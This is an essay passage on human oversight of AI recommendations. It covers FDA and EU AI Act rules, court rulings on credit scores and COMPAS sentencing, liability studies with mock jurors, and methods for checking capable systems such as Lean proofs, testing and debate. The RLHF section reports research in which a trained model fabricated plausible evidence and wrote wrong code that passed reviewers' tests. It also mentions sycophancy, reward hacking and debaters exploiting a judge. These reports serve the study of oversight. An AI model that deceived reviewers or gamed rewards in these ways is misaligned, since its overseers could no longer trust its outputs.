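The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance, dated 29 January, that replaced a version from three weeks earlier. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state in plain language whom the software is for, what inputs it needs, how they built it, what data they used and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. The FDA wants adequate background information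 even if the software is complex or proprietary.

The "basis" of a recommendation could mean how the model works or the evidence for its answer. Most of what the FDA lists is evidence. In one of its examples, a program ranks cancer drugs and identifies the clinical studies that best match the patient. A doctor who disagrees with the ranking can read those studies, whatever algorithm the program uses.

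But the FDA also wants doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. Another example is a program that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. It fails the fourth criterion because the doctor can't tell which information it uses, whether the results would carry over to other patients, or which "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

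An opaque model could still qualify, because the FDA asks for a summary rather than the model's weights and mentions machine learning as one approach a developer might describe. The developer of a neural network would probably use an attribution method to list the key variables. Attribution methods often produce conflicting results, but the guidance sets no test of whether the list reflects how the model reached its output.

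PE-TER fails the first criterion because it analyses a CT scan, so it would count as a device however well its output was explained. A product that fails can still be sold, but the FDA can apply its rules for devices, which may include a review before sale. The exemption therefore partly replaces the regulator's check with the doctor's own.

If the developers rebuilt PE-TER to work from the radiologist's written report, it would still recommend a single treatment, and the FDA prefers software that gives the doctor options to consider. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate, but both the full dose and monitoring are defensible here. A ranked list of treatments would have a better chance of avoiding those rules. Even then, the FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely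 to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It also says urgency increases *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion.

The criterion concerns what software lets a doctor do. A doctor with time and good documentation may still accept or ignore a recommendation without much thought, as many radiologists did in the study by Lebovitz and colleagues.

### The power to override in Europe

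Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify when a reviewer should override a recommendation. Even if she knows that people over-rely on machines, she can't tell from that which recommendation is wrong, and overriding more often just to be safe could make things worse.

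Article 86 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* gives someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on certain high-risk systems the right to ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right applies even if a person made the final decision. A bank might then have to tell a customer whether its loan officer weighed a low credit score against other facts or simply accepted it.

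The right covers only systems with uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services. If PE-TER were high-risk only because it is a medical device, Dr. Parker would have the power to override it, but her patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

In 2026, the European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include Article 14. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter and seems to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so an organisation might argue that nobody can use the Article 86 right yet.

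### What a refused customer can learn

A court has decided what an explanation must contain under an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight, but the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

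In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to calculate her score. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An expert appointed by a Vienna court had instead thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule.

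This is a counterfactual explanation, which someone with access to the system can test. The words "actually applied" also seem to require the explanation to be faithful to the system. An explanation based on equal weights would fail if it didn't fit the real rating, and so, presumably, would an explanation of a second model that only imitates the first.

Such an explanation would have helped Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner who found an error in his COMPAS inputs but couldn't show how it had affected his score. But it wouldn't have shown whether the corrected score was a good prediction. A customer who learns that she would have got the contract if she had lived at another address knows what decided her case, but she still has to argue that her address is a poor predictor of whether she pays her bills.

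Dun & Bradstreet had refused to disclose more because of trade secrets. The court ruled that a company in this position must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A country can't have a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but a decision can still qualify if a human signs it. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a company "draws strongly" on it. A loan officer's involvement may therefore make little legal difference if she nearly always follows the score. If she uses real judgment, the customer may have to turn to Article 86 of the AI Act instead.

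### A secret score at sentencing

An American court was more tolerant of secrecy. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. The sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the scores. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because their developer kept the method secret.

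In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, ruling that a judge can consider a COMPAS score without violating a defendant's right to due process if the judge observes certain limits. Loomis couldn't see how COMPAS weighed the facts, but he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the scores. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

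Under the ruling, judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also can't be the "determinative factor" in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and any report containing the scores must include these warnings:

- The developer has treated its method as a trade secret and not disclosed how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
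- The scores come from group data, so they identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- The developer designed it for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

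The court expects judges to use their discretion, and it cites the corrections department's forecast that staff will disagree with such scores in about 10 percent of cases. But the ruling is hard to apply to a judge who disagrees with a score. Suppose she allows supervision in the community when the risk of a new offence is below 50 percent, and she puts this offender's risk at 40 percent based on everything else she knows. If a high score is twice as common among people who reoffend as among those who don't, it raises the odds from 2:3 to 4:3, or 57 percent. The score is only one factor among many, but it has decided the case. If the ruling forbids this, she can use a score only when it wouldn't change her decision.

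Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to clarify that a judge may "consider" COMPAS, meaning observe it and weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it. This distinction doesn't help with the judge at 57 percent, who has weighed the score and changed her mind because of it.

The trial judge avoided the problem by using the scores to corroborate a conclusion he had already reached. But COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, which he had already taken into account. He may have counted the same evidence twice, like the radiologist whose system responded to the shadow she had already seen, and none of the five warnings covers this risk.

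Justice Abrahamson, also writing separately, thought the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The developer had asked to submit a brief, but the court refused. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. This would at least show whether they had thought about the individual defendant or merely repeated the warnings.

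### Jurors and a missed brain bleed

A doctor who disagrees with a system also has to think about being sued. There are few precedents, so researchers have put invented cases to mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 1,334 American adults read about radiologists who had missed an abnormality, then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient, with a "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

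*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that jurors were more likely to side with the plaintiff when a radiologist missed something an AI system had flagged. In a story about a missed brain bleed, 72.9 percent sided with the plaintiff when the system had flagged the bleed, compared with 50 percent when the system had also missed it and a little over 56 percent when the story didn't mention AI. In a second story, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7 percent sided with the plaintiff when the system had flagged the cancer, again more than when it had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors blamed the radiologist when they learned the system's error rate.

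Jurors can reasonably take the flag into account, since it gave the radiologist a reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often the flags are wrong. Suppose 5 percent of scans show a bleed, and the system correctly classifies 90 percent of scans with a bleed and 90 percent of those without one. In 1,000 scans, it raises 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so a good radiologist would dismiss about two flags out of three. A jury hears only about a case in which the flag was right and the patient came to harm, so without the error rate it might think overriding a flag is unusual.

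Jurors also care about how the radiologist reached the decision. In a later experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the system flagged. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) reports that nearly 75 percent sided with the plaintiff if the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53 percent after two readings. The diagnosis was wrong in both versions, so jurors were giving credit for care. A second reading takes time, though, and a radiologist who repeats the same mistake gets the same credit as one who looks harder.

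### Rejecting a recommended dose

Treatment differs from detection because a patient may be harmed whichever option the doctor chooses. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about a chemotherapy dose. Depending on the version, the system recommended the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

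| Doctor's decision | Dose given | US laypeople (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German laypeople (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected standard advice | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper gives one of the physicians' ratings as 60.07, which must be a typo for 6.07.) The researchers included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas lay juries usually decide such cases in the United States.

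Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that all three groups judged a doctor about equally reasonable for accepting or rejecting nonstandard advice, and they conclude that doctors have more discretion in that situation. But the table also lets us compare doctors who gave the same dose. American laypeople rated a doctor 0.42 points lower for going against the system, whichever dose the patient got, and 0.29 points lower for giving a nonstandard dose. When the system recommends a nonstandard dose, accepting the advice avoids the first penalty but incurs the second, so the two nearly cancel out. A doctor who rejects that advice is still rated lower for going against the system, even though she follows standard practice.

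Dr. Parker would be in the worst position. PE-TER recommends the full dose, and so does the American guideline for most patients. If she chooses monitoring and the patient has another clot, she will have rejected standard advice, whereas if she gives the full dose and the patient bleeds, she will have followed it. She therefore has a legal reason, unrelated to this patient's kidneys, old bleed or fears, to prefer the drug.

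These ratings come from people who read a short story online. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and an expert could tell them that monitoring is a recognised option for some patients with small clots.

### Do the rules reward good judgment?

The FDA's criterion assumes that doctors will use their own judgment, and Article 14 protects their power to override the system. Yet having that power may also expose them to blame. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. The researchers found that people consistently held doctors more liable than the companies that sold the system, the hospitals that adopted it or the regulators.

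Even a small risk of blame can change a decision. The radiologist with the faint shadow correctly put the chance of disease at 9.5 percent after the flag. Her threshold for a further test was 10 percent, because the benefit to a sick patient was nine times the harm to a healthy one. If she raises that ratio to ten to account for the danger of a lawsuit, her threshold falls to 1/11, or 9.1 percent, and she orders the test. Bernstein worries about this kind of "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra scans and exams that raise costs and make patients anxious.

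Some pressure to take flags seriously could be useful. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues gave the system's predictions too little weight relative to their own views, and fear of lawsuits might correct that. But that fear would push a doctor towards the flag whether or not she had good grounds for rejecting it, so it would raise her switching rate and lower her resisting rate.

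Liability could also discourage doctors from recording their own judgment before they see the system's. After a bad outcome, a plaintiff's lawyer would see from that record exactly when the doctor overrode a correct recommendation. The record could also help the doctor if it showed that she had looked at the case twice and had a reason to disagree, but a cautious doctor may prefer to leave no record of disagreeing.

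In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. The liability shield would protect a doctor who followed a wrong recommendation. It might not protect the radiologist in the mock trials, whose own reading led to the harm when the system was right. In that case, deferring to the system would become safer, but overriding it would be as risky as before. Disclosure could do more for a doctor who overrides, since jurors were less inclined to blame the radiologist once they knew how often the system was wrong.

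## What can a reviewer do when the system is more capable than they are?

A radiologist who looks at a scan again may find the bleed that a system flagged, because she knows what a bleed looks like. A second look is less useful to a reviewer who couldn't have reached the answer herself. If a system recommends an unusual drug for a rare cancer and gives a family doctor a page of reasons, she can confirm that the page quotes the patient's record correctly and that the studies it cites exist. But she can't tell whether those studies outweigh the ones it leaves out, and she may agree with the page just because it is fluent.

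Some answers, such as a path through a maze, are easy to check even for a reviewer who couldn't have found them. Verifying an answer means establishing whether it is right by a method that doesn't depend on how convincing the reasons sound. An explanation can help by showing the reviewer where to look, but she can sometimes verify an answer without one.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the clearest method for checking an argument that the reviewer can't follow. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes both a theorem and its proof as code. The reviewer can then run a program that rejects the proof unless every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results.

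On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, but the three withdrawn papers did not. Lean catches sign errors that a tired reader can miss. Mathematicians have to check the other 400 or so papers without code by reading the proofs.

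A mathematician who doubts a result that has code can run the check instead of arguing about the proof, but she must also make sure that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. An author who writes this for Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, has written something false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, so this mistake would be found. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required *a*, *b* and *c* to be the same positive number, the theorem would be trivial, since 2*aⁿ* never equals *aⁿ*, and Lean would accept the proof.

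Among 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean hasn't checked the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI never said the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

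Checking the statement can itself be a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Just the definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of code, and the post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. The post argues that the code's proof of the statement is the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense, because a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false.

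Running the check can be hard too. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how its model Claude produced a full proof in about eleven days, with only Lean's standard axioms and no steps marked "sorry", Lean's word for an unproved step. The code ran to 13 million lines. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at it, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend them a machine with 96 processor cores.

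Once people have made these checks, they have little left to dispute. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

But mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. A mathematician commented in Quanta Magazine that a formal proof had made the field confident of another recent result, although the work of digesting the original argument had only just begun. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its 722 papers similarly called the release "the beginning, not the completion". In such cases, a reviewer can know that the system is right without understanding how it reached the result.

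### Testing a program

Most software comes without a proof that it is correct, so reviewers test it on inputs for which they know the correct output. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. If a program fails on one input in ten, three tests chosen at random have a 73 percent chance of missing the fault (0.9³). With 34 tests, the chance falls to about 3 percent.

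Reviewers tend to write only a few simple tests. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten students experienced in Python to judge programs a language model had written for difficult exercises. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, whereas the exercises came with about 34 each. In the main study, they approved 29.6 percent of the wrong programs.

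The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it when its programs passed the two easiest tests for each exercise. They chose this reward because students in the pilot study had often relied on a few simple tests. They later found that the reward matched the students' judgments almost as well as those judgments matched each other. The model hardly improved at the exercises, but the students now approved 47.9 percent of its wrong programs. They spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The new programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test that a student wrote.

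How much this matters depends on how often the model is right. Suppose half of its programs are correct and a reviewer approves 90 percent of the correct ones. Before the extra training, 75 percent of the programs she approves would be correct, and afterwards only 65 percent. If 95 percent of the model's programs were correct, about 97 percent of those she approves would be correct even after the training, but mostly because of the model's accuracy rather than her review.

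For a small but critical program, developers can write down exactly what it must do and prove that it does so. The reviewer then checks the written requirements, much as a mathematician checks the statement of a theorem. Proofs and tests will not show her that the requirements leave out something the users need.

### Rewarding what people approve of

Developers often train language models on human approval, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score well. The worry is that a model can raise its score by making wrong answers more convincing, not just by giving better answers.

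Wen and colleagues also tested this with questions about long stories. Reviewers had three minutes to decide whether the model's answer was right, with the story and the model's argument in front of them. They approved 41.0 percent of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65.1 percent after. With a different reward model, the figure rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. The trained model made up evidence that sounded more plausible, and it contradicted itself less often.

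In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues had trained the model. The training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good, not for being true. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one setting, using the full stories and a newer language model, and training raised the model's accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

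The cut stories aren't the whole explanation, though. When the critics put them back but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The critics didn't repeat the study with human reviewers. In the programming task, the training code cut off about a third of the exercises and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read. So Wen and colleagues show that people can approve more of a model's wrong answers after its training, but their figures are a poor guide to the size of this effect in ordinary training.

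Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and point out that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in real products. Later work examines how this behaviour arises. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which people's preferences push a trained model towards telling them what they want to hear. For a reviewer, that would mean fewer disagreements and more false confirmation. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) finds that models exploit a reward for changing beliefs when the reward doesn't specify how to change them.

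### A second model as critic

If a reviewer can't find the mistakes, another model might find them for her. In each round of debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model gives a solution, a second criticises it, the first replies, and a judge decides whether the solution is correct.

Suppose the solution is a program that averages a list of numbers. The critic objects that it will crash if the list is empty, and the first model replies that the list is never empty. The reviewer can run the program on an empty list, then look up whether such lists occur. She might never have thought of this test, but she can carry it out. The result doesn't depend on whether the critic is trustworthy. A vague criticism, such as that the program is badly designed, would not give her a test to run.

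Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were better critics but also produced answers that were harder to criticise, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts. Whether a reviewer gains from more capable models therefore depends on whether the models' skill at criticism grows faster than the difficulty of criticising their answers.

Some evidence suggests that a critic doesn't need to be as capable as the model it criticises. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered only 15.7 percent of the questions correctly, but a much stronger model agreed with 95.3 percent of its verdicts on other answers. However, the stronger model may have been wrong, and a high rate of agreement doesn't always take skill, since a critic that approved everything would have done just as well if 95 percent of the answers had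 been correct. The test also involved no people, so it doesn't show that a human reviewer would know which criticisms to accept.

### Two models in debate

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the model with the true answer should have an advantage.

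*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical debate set-up. The judge chooses between two statements on an unfamiliar topic, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, and states how confident she is. Two copies of the same model then each defend one statement over three rounds. In each round, both write up to 100 words at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. The judge then chooses again.

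Early results on debate depended on the debaters knowing something the judge didn't. Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debating models read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges more, and optimising the debaters' arguments to be persuasive helped the judges further. When a single model argued for an assigned answer instead, judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate. Carro and colleagues note that in later work without a hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

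Two recent studies used human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about Covid. Half were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. The judges could question the models between turns. The study by Carro and colleagues had 507 participants across five conditions.

| Study | Help given | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
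|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Guessing alone could account for about 9 points of the 16-point gain in the third row. The judges chose between two statements, so random guesses would be right half the time, and the judges began below that level. The percentages fit 53 correct answers from 92 people after the debate, which isn't clearly better than chance.

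People's confidence was a useful sign of whether they were right. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments that people were at least 85 percent sure of after a debate, 75 percent were right, though this left just 28 percent of the judgments. A hospital could act on the confident judgments and send the rest elsewhere.

The single adviser is also too weak to be a fair comparison. In both studies it argued for the right answer only half the time, so nobody could gain by simply trusting it. When the adviser in the Covid study contradicted a judge, the judge switched to its answer 75 percent of the time if it was right and 51 percent of the time if it was wrong. Judges could tell the difference to some extent, but they gave up about half of their correct answers when the adviser argued against them. A system that reviewers use at work is usually right far more than half the time, and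 the question for them is whether they can do better than simply accepting its recommendations.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge answers from a system more capable than they are. In the first study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from a language model that was right 75 percent of the time. After talking to the model, they were right 71 percent of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both sides. They did no better overall, but they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

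The second study gave people much more time. Each of the 106 participants answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list from the model of points to look up. Participants with the list were right 73 percent of the time, and those without it 74 percent. The model's answers were again right 75 percent of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted all of the model's answers, and the research made them more confident in those answers even when they were wrong.

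In the first study, people who caught an error had often led the model to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this will keep working, because a more capable model may be wrong without contradicting itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also cites a study of four oversight methods. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the gap in capability between the system and its overseer grew.

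Accepting every recommendation isn't a general solution either. Researchers could tell that it worked well in these experiments because they knew the correct answers. If nobody can answer a type of question without the system, nobody can measure its accuracy on that type, so a reviewer has no track record to justify deferring to it. Debate and criticism are most needed for these questions, but researchers also find them hardest to test there.

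Developers can use debate in training as well, with another model as the judge. Carro and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. But they also cite a study in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Choices that no test can settle

Dr. Parker's disagreement with PE-TER is partly about facts. A much more capable system might predict this patient's risks better than any doctor, and a hospital could test its predictions against what happens to many patients. Suppose the system estimates a 4 percent risk of a new clot without treatment. If the full dose lowers that to 0.8 percent and adds 5 percentage points of bleeding risk, as in the earlier example, the drug prevents 3.2 clots for every 5 bleeds it causes. The full dose is then worthwhile only if a new clot is at least 5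 / 3.2, or about 1.6, times as bad as a major bleed.

No proof, test or later outcome can show whether taking a blood thinner is the right choice for a patient who has had a clot. If the patient declines the drug and has another clot, declining may still have been right for someone who fears a bleed far more. A debate between two models wouldn't settle this either, because both could be telling the truth. One could describe the clot vividly and the other the bleed, and the patient might side with whichever model wrote better.

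Dr. Parker can still tell the patient in plain words that the drug prevents about three clots for every five major bleeds it causes, preferably before either of them sees which option the system favours. The closest she can get to verifying the patient's preference is to check whether it is stable. She can describe the same risks differently, such as by giving the chance of avoiding a clot, and see whether the patient's answer changes. If it does, the patient may need more time or a clearer account of the options.
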